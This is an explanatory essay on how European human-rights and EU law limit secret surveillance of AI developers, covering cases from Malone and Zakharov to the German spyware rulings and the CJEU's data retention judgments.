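# European human-rights limits on monitoring AI developers

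## When may a single developer be watched in secret?

A government that fears dangerous AI may want to monitor the people who develop it, and European human-rights law limits how far it can go. People under secret surveillance cannot object to it while it lasts, so European courts examine the law behind the surveillance before the facts of an operation. Many surveillance laws have failed at that stage. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds all EU members and other states such as the United Kingdom, protects private life and correspondence. Public authorities may interfere with either only "in accordance with the law", and only where a democratic society needs the interference for an aim such as national security or the prevention of crime. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the Convention, gave the first condition, the test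 of legality, its present meaning for wiretaps in *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984).

### What the law has to spell out

At the trial of James Malone, an antique dealer charged with handling stolen goods, the prosecution admitted that police had tapped his telephone on a warrant from the Home Secretary. No English statute governed tapping. When Malone sued, the High Court judge reasoned that tapping was lawful because nothing made it unlawful, but said the subject cried out for legislation. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the tap was lawful in England but still found a violation of Article 8. It held that a law, in the Convention's sense, must make reasonably clear how much discretion officials have and how they are to use it. The English arrangements did not meet this standard because nobody could say with any certainty which parts were legal rules and which the government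 could change at will.

Lawyers call an ordinary law foreseeable if people can work out, with advice if need be, what will follow from their actions and adjust their conduct. The judges in *Malone* saw that this test could not apply unchanged to wiretaps, since a suspect who could predict the tap would stop talking. Instead, the public must be able to learn from the law in what kind of circumstances, and on what conditions, the authorities may listen. An AI developer therefore has a right to find out from published rules what sort of conduct could lead police to read her email, but no right to know whether they are reading it this week.

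Over the next two decades the Court turned this idea into a list, which it restated in *Weber and Saravia v Germany* (2006). A journalist and another applicant, both living in Uruguay, had challenged a German law under which the foreign intelligence service searched international calls for keywords. They lost, because the Court thought the German law detailed enough, but later judgments kept coming back to the list. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop* (2021), a study of automation in policing, gives its six items. A law on secret surveillance must specify:

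- the nature of the offences that may lead to an interception order;
- the categories of people whom the authorities may target;
- a limit on how long the surveillance lasts;
- the procedure for examining, using and storing the material;
- the precautions for passing it to anyone else;
- the circumstances in which officials may or must erase it.

The first two items on the Court's list, the offences and the categories of people, determine who can become a target. The remaining items govern what happens afterwards, and a competent drafter can copy them from existing statutes with few changes. The hard part of writing a surveillance law for AI research would therefore be naming the offence and the people. The Court has since adapted the list for mass collection, where there is no individual target.

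### Two sample definitions

A parliament might want to let its security service intercept the communications of "anyone training a model above a stated amount of computation". Developers can estimate this amount, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, before they start. For the most common type of language model, a rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²², operations. An official with the same figures would get the same answer, so the threshold leaves little room for discretion. EU law already uses a computation threshold to single out the largest general-purpose models.

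Drafters would still have to settle whether a person who downloads a finished model and retrains it slightly has "used" the computation that went into the original, whether several short runs are added together, and whether abandoned runs count. If a paragraph of definitions answered these questions, the phrase would probably satisfy the foreseeability requirement.

A threshold would still be a poor basis for secret surveillance. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025), an analysis of European data retention law, quotes the *Weber* requirement as "a definition of the categories of people liable to have their telephones tapped". A threshold supplies such a definition, but it covers a hospital laboratory, a doctoral student with time on a national supercomputer and the whole technical staff of a large company, without giving any reason to suspect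 them of anything. In *Gillan and Quinton v United Kingdom* (2010), the Court considered a comparable power under the Terrorism Act 2000, which let British police stop and search people without reasonable suspicion if senior officers and a minister had approved its use. The Court found the power neither sufficiently confined nor subject to adequate safeguards against abuse, so it failed the test of legality, even though stop and search, unlike secret surveillance, happens in the open. A threshold may well be adequate for deciding who must report to the state, but a decision to intercept someone's messages in secret must be based on evidence about that person.

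The other sample definition, "anyone doing research that could lead to general AI", runs into problems at a much earlier stage. "Could" sets no minimum probability, so the definition can cover research on memory chips, optimisation theorems or how infants learn words. "General AI" has no agreed test, and serious people already disagree about whether existing systems qualify. Two officials might read the same grant application and reach opposite conclusions while both applying the text correctly. A researcher who wanted to stay outside the definition would have to change profession.

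The phrase about general AI would very likely fail, although a government defending it would have some case law on its side. The Strasbourg Court does not require a statute to list every act that may lead to surveillance, and it has said more than once that threats to national security are hard to define in advance. The government could also argue that the statute has to be open-ended because AI changes quickly. In *Szabó and Vissy v Hungary* (2016), the Court accepted that a reference to terrorist threats gave citizens a sufficient indication of what might lead to surveillance. But terrorism has a core meaning in criminal codes and decided cases, which a judge can use to assess a surveillance request. The phrase about general AI is much closer to the provision in *Roman Zakharov v Russia* (2015), which allowed interception on information about events endangering the country's national, military,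 economic or ecological security. Russian law did not define those events, and the Court concluded that officials had almost unlimited discretion.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar faced this problem in drafting the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. The US bill has not become law, and American courts would test it against the US Constitution. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also covers systems that fall short of this. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, the bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as one that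 "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. A system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy.

The list improves on the words "could lead to", but some of its traits are vaguer than others. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Specialists can test for help with weapons design, and a statute could name the test. Deceiving humans is much vaguer, since almost any chatbot can do it when a user asks for a bluff. Another trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. As Reason points out, people could argue about "greatly", but the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. On that reading, the bill clearly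 covers the large laboratories, which are already in breach. It is less clear who else it covers. Possession is enough, so a person who keeps a capable downloaded model on a home computer might fall under it, and a developer may not learn whether a model has one of the traits until training is over.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems, but so far it does not cover precursors. More than 70 members of the two Houses have asked the prime minister to back it, and the government does not support it. The UK belongs to the Convention, so if Parliament passed a law like this and police used it to justify surveillance, Strasbourg's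 test would apply. Much would then depend on how the law defined superintelligence and how early in a project "development" begins.

### What the authorities need before they watch one person

Secret surveillance requires more than a clear law, and the Court set out most of the further conditions in *Klass v Germany* (1978), a case that the government won. A German statute of 1968 allowed the intelligence services to open letters and listen to telephone calls without telling the person concerned. Five German lawyers, including a judge and a public prosecutor, challenged it although they had no evidence that anyone had listened to them. The Court let the complaint proceed because it considered that the mere existence of a law allowing secret surveillance interferes with the rights of everyone who uses the post or the telephone.

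*Zakharov* later refined this rule. People can challenge a surveillance law without proof of being a target if the law could apply to them and their country offers no effective way to complain. If there is an effective remedy, they have to show that their own situation puts them at risk. AI developers would seldom have trouble showing this. A statute that singles out developers puts each of them at risk, so even a developer the police had never contacted could challenge it in court.

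The *Klass* judges accepted that a democracy threatened by spies and terrorists has to be able to watch some people secretly, but they warned that a state could destroy democracy on the pretext of defending it. They upheld the German law because of the conditions it set. The authorities needed factual indications that a particular person was planning, committing or had committed one of certain serious offences. They also had to show that other methods had no prospect of success or would be considerably harder. They could watch the suspect and the suspect's presumed contacts, but they could not monitor the general population in search of suspects.

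In *Zakharov*, the Court treated the factual basis for surveillance as central. Roman Zakharov, an editor, complained that Russian mobile operators had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to all calls. Russian law required a judge's order, but the Court found that judges did not in practice check whether there was a reasonable suspicion against the person or whether the tap was necessary, and that the law kept some of the relevant material from them. The law also allowed interception for a wide range of offences, including pickpocketing. Because the service could access calls without showing the operator an order, it was technically able to bypass the judge. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, unanimously found a violation.

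Under the Court's standard, the authority that approves a tap must be able to verify factual indications that the person is planning, committing or has committed criminal acts, or other acts that may give rise to secret surveillance, such as acts endangering national security. So the Convention does not strictly require a suspected crime, but it does require an act that the law has already marked out as a ground for surveillance, and facts that link this person to it. Working on advanced AI meets neither requirement, and nor does knowing a lot about pathogens and owning many graphics cards.

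Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy, who worked for an organisation critical of the Hungarian government, challenged the powers of an anti-terrorism police unit. For intelligence purposes, the unit could secretly search homes, open mail and record electronic communications with the approval of the minister of justice. It did not have to give the minister the facts behind its suspicion. The Court held that approval by a politician in the executive is not a sufficient safeguard. It prefers a judge, and accepts another body only if that body is independent of the executive. It also interpreted "necessary" in Article 8 to mean that surveillance must be strictly necessary both for protecting democratic institutions in general and for obtaining vital intelligence in the particular operation. A minister's general view that AI is a grave danger would not meet the second requirement, because it does not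 explain why the police need one researcher's messages.

A minister also signed the orders in *Klass*, but the Court reached a different result because Germany had stronger safeguards. An independent commission reviewed the minister's orders and could end them, and a parliamentary board supervised the system as a whole. Hungary had no comparable check on individual orders. The Court has also grown stricter since 1978, as surveillance has become cheaper and more intrusive, so a government would be unwise to rely on *Klass* for a new system.

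The rule on prior approval is looser in emergencies, but it still applies. In urgent cases, Russian officials could act for up to 48 hours without a judge's order. The Court did not object to an urgent procedure as such. It objected that the judge could only decide whether to extend the tap, and had no power to rule on whether the case had really been urgent or to order the recordings destroyed. This could matter if police feared that a developer would release a dangerous model within hours. They could start surveillance at once, but a judge would need both of those powers afterwards.

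The Court has not set a maximum length for secret surveillance. The German statute allowed three months and required a fresh application for each renewal. The Russian rules allowed six months at a time. The Court could accept that length, but outside criminal investigations no rule required the surveillance to stop once the reason for it had gone. Hungary allowed 90 days and a renewal, but it was unclear from the text whether the surveillance could be renewed more than once. Training runs and research projects often last for months, so investigators would have some incentive to keep a tap going until the model was finished. Each extension would need facts that still supported the suspicion.

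The target must later find out about the surveillance, or at least be able to. In *Klass* the Court accepted that the authorities may stay silent for as long as telling the person would defeat the purpose. By *Zakharov* it expected them to tell the person as soon as they could do so without harm. In *Kennedy v United Kingdom* (2010), however, the Court approved a system without notification because anyone who suspected surveillance could go to a special tribunal, which could examine secret files whether or not the person had any evidence. Russia and Hungary offered neither notification nor an adequate substitute. In Russia, people learned of a tap only if the recordings turned up in a criminal case against them, so an innocent person had practically no remedy. Most developers whom the police might watch by mistake would be in that position, since they would never be charged.

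### The German rules on hacking a device

A wiretap on a telephone line reveals little when messages are encrypted, so police in several countries install spyware on the phone or computer itself. German law distinguishes two uses of this spyware. In source interception, it copies current communications on the device, before encryption or after decryption. In an online search, it reads whatever the device holds, which for a programmer could include years of notes, code, drafts and private photographs. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has developed stricter rules for both than the European Court of Human Rights has so far.

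In February 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision of North Rhine-Westphalian law that let the state's domestic intelligence agency break into computers. The Court derived from the German constitution a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, reasoning that a person's computer, taken as a whole, reveals far more than any single conversation. The state may secretly break into one only if facts point to a concrete danger to an exceptionally important interest. These interests include life, limb and personal freedom, as well as public goods on which the foundations or existence of the state, or the foundations of human existence, depend. In principle, a judge must approve the intrusion beforehand, and the law must protect the most intimate parts of private life.

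A concrete danger in this sense requires an individual case, a likelihood of harm within a foreseeable time unless someone intervenes, and identifiable people as the source of that harm. The Court relaxed the time requirement slightly. Spyware can be permissible before anyone can show that the harm is likely to come soon, if specific facts already point to a threat to such an interest from specific people. Suppositions and general rules of experience are not enough by themselves.

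Those conditions apply to preventing harm. For criminal investigations, the Code of Criminal Procedure lets police intercept communications only if they suspect an offence that is on a statutory list of serious crimes and is also serious in the individual case. Defendants do litigate over which offences the list covers. Burhoff (2026), in *StPO II*, describes a July 2026 decision of the Regional Court of Gera in an investigation into breaches of official secrecy. The suspect had complained about a physical examination and a DNA analysis, and the court declared both unlawful. The case also raised the questions of whether breach of official secrecy is a ground for interception and whether police may use unlawful chance finds as a lead. Online searches are limited to a narrower list of especially serious crimes, and a panel of judges has to approve them, for one month at a time.

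In two decisions of 24 June 2025, known as *Trojaner I* and *Trojaner II* after the German word for the spyware, the Federal Constitutional Court, which sits in Karlsruhe, considered how serious an offence must be to justify source interception. In *Trojaner I*, it upheld the power of police in North Rhine-Westphalia to use source interception to prevent terrorist offences. *Trojaner II* concerned criminal investigations. The court held that source interception is a very serious interference with both the secrecy of telecommunications and the computer right of 2008, because the police have to break into the whole device even if they copy only messages. It therefore struck down the power for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. It also found a formal defect in the provision on online searches, because parliament had failed to name one of the rights it was restricting, but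 left the provision in force until parliament repaired it.

German police rarely use spyware. *Polizei hackt alle fünf Tage mit Staatstrojanern* (Meister, 2026) reports official figures showing that in 2024 courts ordered 129 operations and police carried out a record 79, mostly over drug offences. The Bundestag's *Einsatz von „Staatstrojanern“ im Jahr 2024* (2026) reports that, at federal level, the public prosecutor general used source interception in eight investigations and online searches in two. These figures predate the *Trojaner* decisions. They suggest that investigators would be unlikely to use spyware over a vague worry about somebody's research, even if the law let them.

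The European Court of Human Rights may yet develop its own standard for hacking. Kurz (2026) reports in *Hoffnung auf eine Grundsatzentscheidung* that the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders has brought a case there against the German foreign intelligence service's use of spyware. The organisation's lawyer, Niko Härting, wants the Court to strengthen protection against such tools. Until the Court rules, the German decisions bind only German authorities, and other states have to meet the general conditions of *Zakharov* and *Szabó*.

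### A researcher training a model at home

Suppose a former colleague tells the police that a researcher in Cologne is training a dangerous AI model in her flat, on a rack of eight graphics cards, and that she has stopped talking to friends about her work. The police want to read her messages and, if possible, her hard drive.

An application to intercept messages in a criminal investigation has to name an offence, and training an AI model is not a crime in Germany. The EU's AI Act places duties, enforced by fines, on companies that put AI on the market, but it largely exempts research until a system or model reaches the market or goes into use. The colleague's report may be true and still describe lawful conduct, so even strong evidence that she is training the model cannot amount to reasonable suspicion of an offence.

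The police could look for an existing offence behind the training. If her messages to the colleague show that she wants the model to design a pathogen for an attack, they can investigate her under the laws on biological weapons or on the preparation of terrorist violence, which are grave offences on the list for interception. If she is building a tool for breaking into other people's computers, she may be committing the German offence of preparing to spy on data. That offence carried a maximum sentence of two years when the *Trojaner* decisions came out, well below the threshold for using spyware. In both examples the suspicion rests on what she intends to do with the model, and its size and the amount of computation used to train it would be at most supporting details.

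The other route is preventing danger, for which police do not need an offence. The interests at stake are very weighty. A model that might help to kill large numbers of people threatens life, and some fears about AI fit the Karlsruhe court's phrase about the foundations of human existence almost literally. But police would still need facts about this particular model and its developer. The 2008 judgment found general rules of experience insufficient, and "models of this kind can be dangerous" is such a rule. Logs showing that the system had already broken into outside computers would help, as would a message in which the developer announced that she would release it on Friday despite test results that alarmed her. She would not have to intend any harm, because the law on dangers is concerned with what is likely to happen.

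It is harder to say whether a developer may be watched in secret for carelessness than for malice. In a 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed surveillance to begin earlier if a person's own conduct makes it specifically probable that they will commit a terrorist offence in the foreseeable future, even if nobody can yet describe the attack. *Trojaner I* takes the same approach. It is unclear whether judges would extend this to a researcher who is merely reckless. The court's reasoning relies on knowledge of how people come to commit terrorist attacks, for example by attending training camps or declaring their intentions, and nobody has comparable knowledge about researchers who cause accidents with AI.

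Even with a concrete danger, the police would have to explain why they need secrecy. A bomb-maker may set off the bomb or run when officers ring the bell, but a careless researcher may well let them in and switch off the machines. If an open visit would deal with the danger, secret surveillance fails the necessity test because a milder measure would be enough.

If parliament made it a crime to train a model above a certain amount of computation without a licence, the colleague's report, the receipts for the graphics cards and the electricity bill would all become evidence of an offence. A judge could then ask, as in any other case, whether they add up to a reasonable suspicion. In the Cologne case they might not. Eight good consumer cards, each managing about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would together perform roughly 2.5 × 10²² operations in a year of continuous running. On this rough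 estimate, she would need about 400 years to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the licence threshold were anywhere near that level, her hardware would be evidence that she had not committed the offence.

Parliament could lower the threshold enough to cover a single developer, but the offence would then also cover university groups, small companies and a fair number of hobbyists. The lower the threshold, the weaker the link between the offence and any real danger. A person at home who wanted a dangerous model would probably download a capable one and retrain it on new material, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train one from nothing. An offence aimed at that conduct would have to describe what the finished model can do. This raises the same problem as the American precursor traits, but the offence would carry a prison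 sentence. Article 7 of the Convention, which forbids punishment without law, requires criminal offences to be clear enough for people to know which acts will make them liable.

The penalty would matter as much as the definition. After *Trojaner II*, an offence with a maximum of two years could not support the use of spyware in Germany. A maximum of five years would exceed the three-year threshold, but parliament would still have to put the offence on the list, and investigators would still have to show that it was serious in the individual case. According to Sanders and Casar, the American sponsors propose up to 20 years and compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The German constitution sets some limits on raising a maximum sentence to permit surveillance. A sentence has to be proportionate to the wrong and to the offender's guilt, so a long maximum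 for unlicensed computation that had hurt nobody would invite a challenge to the offence itself. The offence's effect on the freedom of research would also invite a challenge.

Defenders of a criminal ban can point out that the state already punishes people for making explosives at home, and intercepts their messages on suspicion of it, without waiting for an explosion. The comparison is fair as to the structure of the law but weaker on evidence. A chemist can say what a given mixture will do, and a judge can rely on that when police ask for a warrant. Often nobody can say what a half-trained model on a private machine will do, even the developer training it, and the police asking for the warrant would know much less than the developer.

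## Why did the Court of Justice reject general data retention, and what does it allow?

A wiretap captures only communications made after a judge approves it, so police who want to know whom a developer contacted last winter, or where her phone was, depend on records made at the time. Telephone and internet companies make such records to route traffic and send bills, but they delete many of them within days. Since the 2000s, European governments have passed laws that require companies to keep these records for weeks, months or years.

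Data retention laws concern metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of communications. EU legislation calls most of this traffic and location data. General and indiscriminate retention is a duty to store the metadata of all users, whether or not anything links them to a threat. The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg has repeatedly ruled against such duties since 2014. It applies the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which protects private life (Article 7), personal data (Article 8) and freedom of expression (Article 11), and it accepts limits on privacy only as far as they are strictly necessary.

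### The Data Retention Directive and what metadata reveal

After the bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006. It required member states to make providers store metadata on telephone calls, internet access, email and internet telephony for 6 to 24 months, so that police could use it against serious crime. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged the directive and the Irish rules in Dublin, and more than 11,000 people challenged Austria's law implementing the directive in Vienna. Both national courts asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid, and it ruled in *Digital Rights Ireland Ltd v Minister for Communications, Marine and Natural Resources* (2014) that it was not.

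The Court accepted that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact because it did not let anyone store what people said or wrote, but still considered the interference particularly serious. *CJEU declares Data Retention Directive invalid*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, says the data could reveal whom a subscriber had communicated with, how, when, where and how often. The Court reasoned that months of such data, taken together, allow very precise conclusions about people's daily habits, homes, movements and social circles.

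Call records show who called whom, when and from where. If an engineer at an AI company called an employment lawyer one day and a journalist the next, anyone with her records could guess that she was about to disclose something about her employer, without hearing the calls. Metadata are also much easier to search than conversations, because they come in a standard format that a computer can sort. In a later judgment the Court described metadata as no less sensitive than content, and in 2020 it warned that retaining them could deter whistleblowers.

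The Court found that the directive interfered with the rights of "practically the entire European population", as quoted in a report on the case by the Irish legal rights organisation FLAC. It agreed that fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim and that stored metadata can help, but rejected the directive because it went further than strictly necessary. The directive covered people with no link to serious crime, even an indirect or remote one, and made no exception for lawyers, doctors and others bound by professional secrecy. It did not limit storage to a particular period, area or group of people. It also left each state to define serious crime, did not require a court or independent body to approve access, and did not require providers to keep the data inside the EU.

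The directive had so many defects that it was unclear which ones had made it invalid. Several governments concluded that they could keep storing everyone's data if they tightened the rules on who could access it.

### The national laws that followed

The day after the judgment, the telecoms company Tele2 Sverige told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing its customers' metadata. The regulator ordered it to continue, because Swedish law still required providers to store all users' metadata for six months. Meanwhile, Britain passed an emergency law that let the home secretary order providers to store metadata for up to 12 months, and the MP Tom Watson was among those who challenged it. The Court decided the two cases together in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016).

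With the Data Retention Directive gone, the Court turned to an older law, Directive 2002/58 on privacy and electronic communications (the ePrivacy Directive). This directive requires communications to be kept confidential, but Article 15 allows states to make exceptions for purposes such as national security and fighting crime. The Court held that the exception must not become the rule, so a law could not require everybody's traffic and location data to be stored to fight crime, however good its rules on access. States could still require targeted retention to fight serious crime, if objective evidence connected the people whose data was kept to such crime.

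Many governments did not accept this. According to the legal journal eucrim, national courts questioned whether the rulings had deprived states of a tool they considered necessary for national security. The Court answered them in two judgments on 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a 1984 British law that ministers had used to direct operators to hand metadata in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required providers to store traffic and location data for a year.

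The Court rejected the British arrangement outright because it gave the agencies everyone's data, including that of people with no known link to a threat. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court repeated that states may not order general retention to fight crime, but made an exception for national security. SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020) explains that a state facing a genuine and serious threat may order general retention for as long as strictly necessary, and may extend the order if the threat continues.

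The Irish case of Graham Dwyer tested the limits of this exception. Dwyer was appealing against his conviction for murdering Elaine O'Hara, and the prosecution had used phone metadata that a 2011 Irish law required operators to keep for two years. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), the European Commission suggested that states could treat particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The Court rejected this because, in its view, even very serious crime differs in kind from activities that could destabilise a country's basic structures. It left the admissibility of the evidence to Irish law, and the Irish courts later upheld the conviction.

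Germany had tried to satisfy the Court with a milder law. It required providers to keep traffic data for 10 weeks and location data for 4 weeks, and excluded content, the websites people visited and data about email. The law had been on hold since 2017, as eucrim notes. Two companies, SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland, challenged it. The German Federal Administrative Court thought the law might be upheld because it covered less data for a shorter time and protected that data well, which made it harder to build a profile of anyone.

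The Court rejected Germany's data retention law in *SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland* (2022). The Local quotes its finding that the law still covered a "very broad set" of data, from which someone could draw very precise conclusions about people's private lives. Ten weeks of call records and four weeks of location data are enough to show where a person sleeps and works and whom she talks to most. Strict access rules did not make the law valid, because the Court treats storing data and accessing it as separate interferences that each need their own justification.

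### Why national security does not free a state from these rules

Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. France, the United Kingdom and several other governments inferred that EU law did not apply when they required data retention for national security. They had a respectable argument, since the ePrivacy Directive also excludes state activities concerning defence and state security.

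The Court held that whether the ePrivacy Directive applies depends on who handles the data. When a law requires a telephone company to store records or pass them on, the company is processing its customers' data, which the directive regulates. Article 15 of the directive also lists national security among the reasons states may restrict confidentiality, which would be unnecessary if the directive covered no national security measures. The Court concluded that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security.

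The ePrivacy Directive does not apply if a security service collects the data itself without placing a duty on a provider, for example by intercepting radio signals with its own antenna. The service is still bound by the national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. If police collect data directly to fight crime, an EU directive on data protection in law enforcement also applies.

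A ministry that wanted to follow AI research could therefore face quite different legal limits depending on its method. A law that made cloud providers forward all their customers' logs to a security service would resemble the British arrangement that the Court ruled against in 2020. If the service instead used its own equipment to copy the traffic on a cable to a data centre, most of the retention rulings would not apply directly, even though it might learn more. This gives states a reason to prefer their own equipment, and critics reasonably call the distinction formal. But services often need a company to open its premises or copy the traffic for them, which can bring the operation under EU law.

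### What each aim permits

*La Quadrature du Net* ranked national security first among the aims a state may pursue, followed by serious crime and serious threats to public security, and then crime in general. The more serious the interference, the more important its aim has to be. The table shows the law after the 2024 ruling on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

| Measure | National security | Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Crime in general |
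|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary general retention of traffic and location data | Yes, during a serious threat | No | No |
| Targeted retention by person or place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quick freezing of existing data | Yes | Yes | No |
| General storage of IP addresses | Yes | Yes | Only if providers keep them strictly separate from other data |
| General storage of customers' identity data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

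**Temporary general retention** requires a threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A general risk of tension or disorder is not enough. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check whether the threat exists. In practice, the exception can last for years. The French government first ordered a year of general retention on this basis in October 2021 and renewed the order in 2022 and 2023.

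**Targeted retention** covers people or places that objective evidence connects to serious crime or a security threat. The people can include suspects in an investigation and offenders likely to commit another serious crime. For places, the Court mentions areas with a high rate of serious crime and sites such as airports and railway stations. Each order must be limited in time, but the state can renew it.

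**Quick freezing** means ordering a provider not to delete data it already holds. It can begin as soon as investigators have a reason to look into a serious offence. The Court has said that, besides suspects, it can also cover the victim, people around the victim, and everyone who was in a certain area at a certain time.

The ranking of aims also determines how retained data may be used later. If providers hold records only because of a national security order, police may not use them to investigate a crime, even a serious one. Otherwise, the ban on storing everyone's data to fight crime would mean little. Data can be used for a more important aim than the one it was retained for. The Court set separate conditions for the automated analysis of retained data.

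The Court later treated IP addresses as less sensitive in a dispute about pirated films and music. Contractors for rights holders collected the IP addresses of connections used to share copyrighted files on file-sharing networks. The French agency Hadopi then asked internet providers for the subscribers' names so that it could warn them. In 2020 the Court had treated general storage of IP addresses as a serious interference because they can help trace a person's path across the internet. It had allowed such storage only against serious crime, which does not include sharing a film.

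On 30 April 2024, the Court held that storing everyone's IP addresses is not necessarily a serious interference. If providers keep IP addresses, customers' identities and other metadata in truly watertight compartments, nobody can combine the data into a picture of someone's life, and the state may use the addresses to fight crime in general. One reason for the ruling was that an IP address can be the only clue to an offence committed online. The Court required regular outside checks on the separation. It also required approval by a court or independent body before the agency linked a person to specific files for a third time, a step that could lead to prosecution and reveal something about that person's tastes or opinions.

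### Governments say that targeted retention does not work

Police usually do not know in advance who will commit a crime, against whom or where. In the Dwyer case, for example, Elaine O'Hara disappeared in August 2012 and her remains were found about 13 months later. Her killer lived in a respectable suburb, and no sensible criterion would have selected him for targeted retention. Quick freezing would have come too late, because without a retention duty most of the location data from the previous summer would probably have been gone. Governments also argue that targeting by area puts whole districts under suspicion, and that mobile networks do not follow administrative boundaries.

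In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, the Court replied that states may not turn general retention from the exception into the rule, even if the cases for targeted retention are difficult to define. It added that the success of criminal proceedings depends on all the means available to investigators, not just one. To reduce the risk of discrimination, it suggested selecting areas for targeted retention by their average rate of serious crime.

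This reply mainly sets a limit and does little to answer the practical objection. The judges do not show that targeted retention would have solved a case like Dwyer's, and it very likely would not have. They accept that some offenders will escape because the records no longer exist, much as the law accepts that some will escape because police may not search every house in a town. Whether this trade-off is justified depends largely on how often police solve crimes that they could not have solved without retained data.

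Belgium tried to follow the Court's suggestion with a 2022 law that requires retention around certain sensitive sites and in judicial districts with at least three serious offences a year per 1,000 inhabitants. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, object that these criteria cover almost the entire country. Both work for digital rights organisations, one of which has a Belgian partner among the law's challengers. Governments could use the same fact to argue that targeting by area either misses most crime or includes nearly everybody. The Belgian Constitutional Court upheld the geographical rules in 2024, so the case now pending before the Court of Justice will probably not settle whether a "targeted" duty may be this broad.

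### Pending changes in Luxembourg, Brussels and Berlin

That case, *Académie Fiscale*, could still change the law considerably. On 3 September 2026, in a non-binding opinion to the Court, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed extending the Hadopi reasoning from IP addresses to all traffic and location data. According to the Court's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), states could require general retention for any of the purposes in the ePrivacy Directive. Providers would have to keep the categories of data in watertight separation throughout storage, and storage would have to be limited to what is strictly necessary. Szpunar would still reject parts of the Belgian law, which does not require such separation and in some circumstances lets providers decide which data to keep and for how long. The judges have begun their deliberations.

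If the Court follows him, the limit that has held since 2014 will largely depend on how databases are designed. Investigators might benefit less than it appears, because a separation that prevents anyone from combining data on calls and movements also prevents police from reconstructing a suspect's week. Much will depend on when a judge may lift the separation for one person. If it is easy to lift, the stored data will be about as revealing as those in *SpaceNet*.

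The European Commission is considering a new EU law on data retention. It ran a consultation from 21 May to 18 June 2025, which covered data such as subscriber details, IP addresses and device locations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation as part of impact assessment*. The trade publication TechNadu reported in *EU Prepares Wider Data Retention Rules, VPN Providers Could Be Affected* that the rules might also reach cloud services and messaging apps. The Commission wanted to finish its impact assessment by the end of March 2026 and possibly present a proposal by the end of June. In July, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), noted that the Commission had not yet published the results. A companion EPRS briefing (2026) called the prospects for a proposal more uncertain than before because at least one influential member state had reservations.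 On 20 November, Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

Germany is pursuing a narrower measure on its own. The cabinet adopted a draft on 22 April 2026, as Gleiss Lutz's *German Government’s draft bill on IP address retention in criminal proceedings* reports, and sent it to the Bundestag in June. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), internet access providers would have to store for three months which IP address each customer used and when, down to the second, and the technical details needed to identify the connection. They could not use this duty to store content or data about which other services a customer used. They would have to keep the addresses separate from all other customer data and delete them when the period ends. These conditions closely follow the Hadopi ruling.

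The three-month period is harder to defend. The Federal Criminal Police Office examined about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), a press release from a party that opposes the bill, cites the finding that storing data for 14 days would have linked about 85% of cases to a connection, and storing it for 26 days about 90%. The extra 12 days would therefore have added about 5 percentage points, and any longer period could add at most another 10. The police and the government reply that other offences may follow a different pattern. They may be right, but the Court requires the period to be no longer than strictly necessary, so the government will need figures for those offences too.

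Experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). Niko Härting, the lawyer in the spyware case pending in Strasbourg, spoke for the German bar association and said the government had chosen the three-month period arbitrarily. He also objected that police could obtain the name behind an IP address even in a case of insult. The draft requires an initial suspicion for such a request, but it doesn't require a judge's order or limit requests to listed offences. Under the Hadopi ruling, these omissions are not necessarily a defect. Supporters of the bill include the IT industry association Bitkom, as heise online's *Cabinet initiates new data retention* reports, and the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the states. The Bundestag had not yet voted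 by mid-November.

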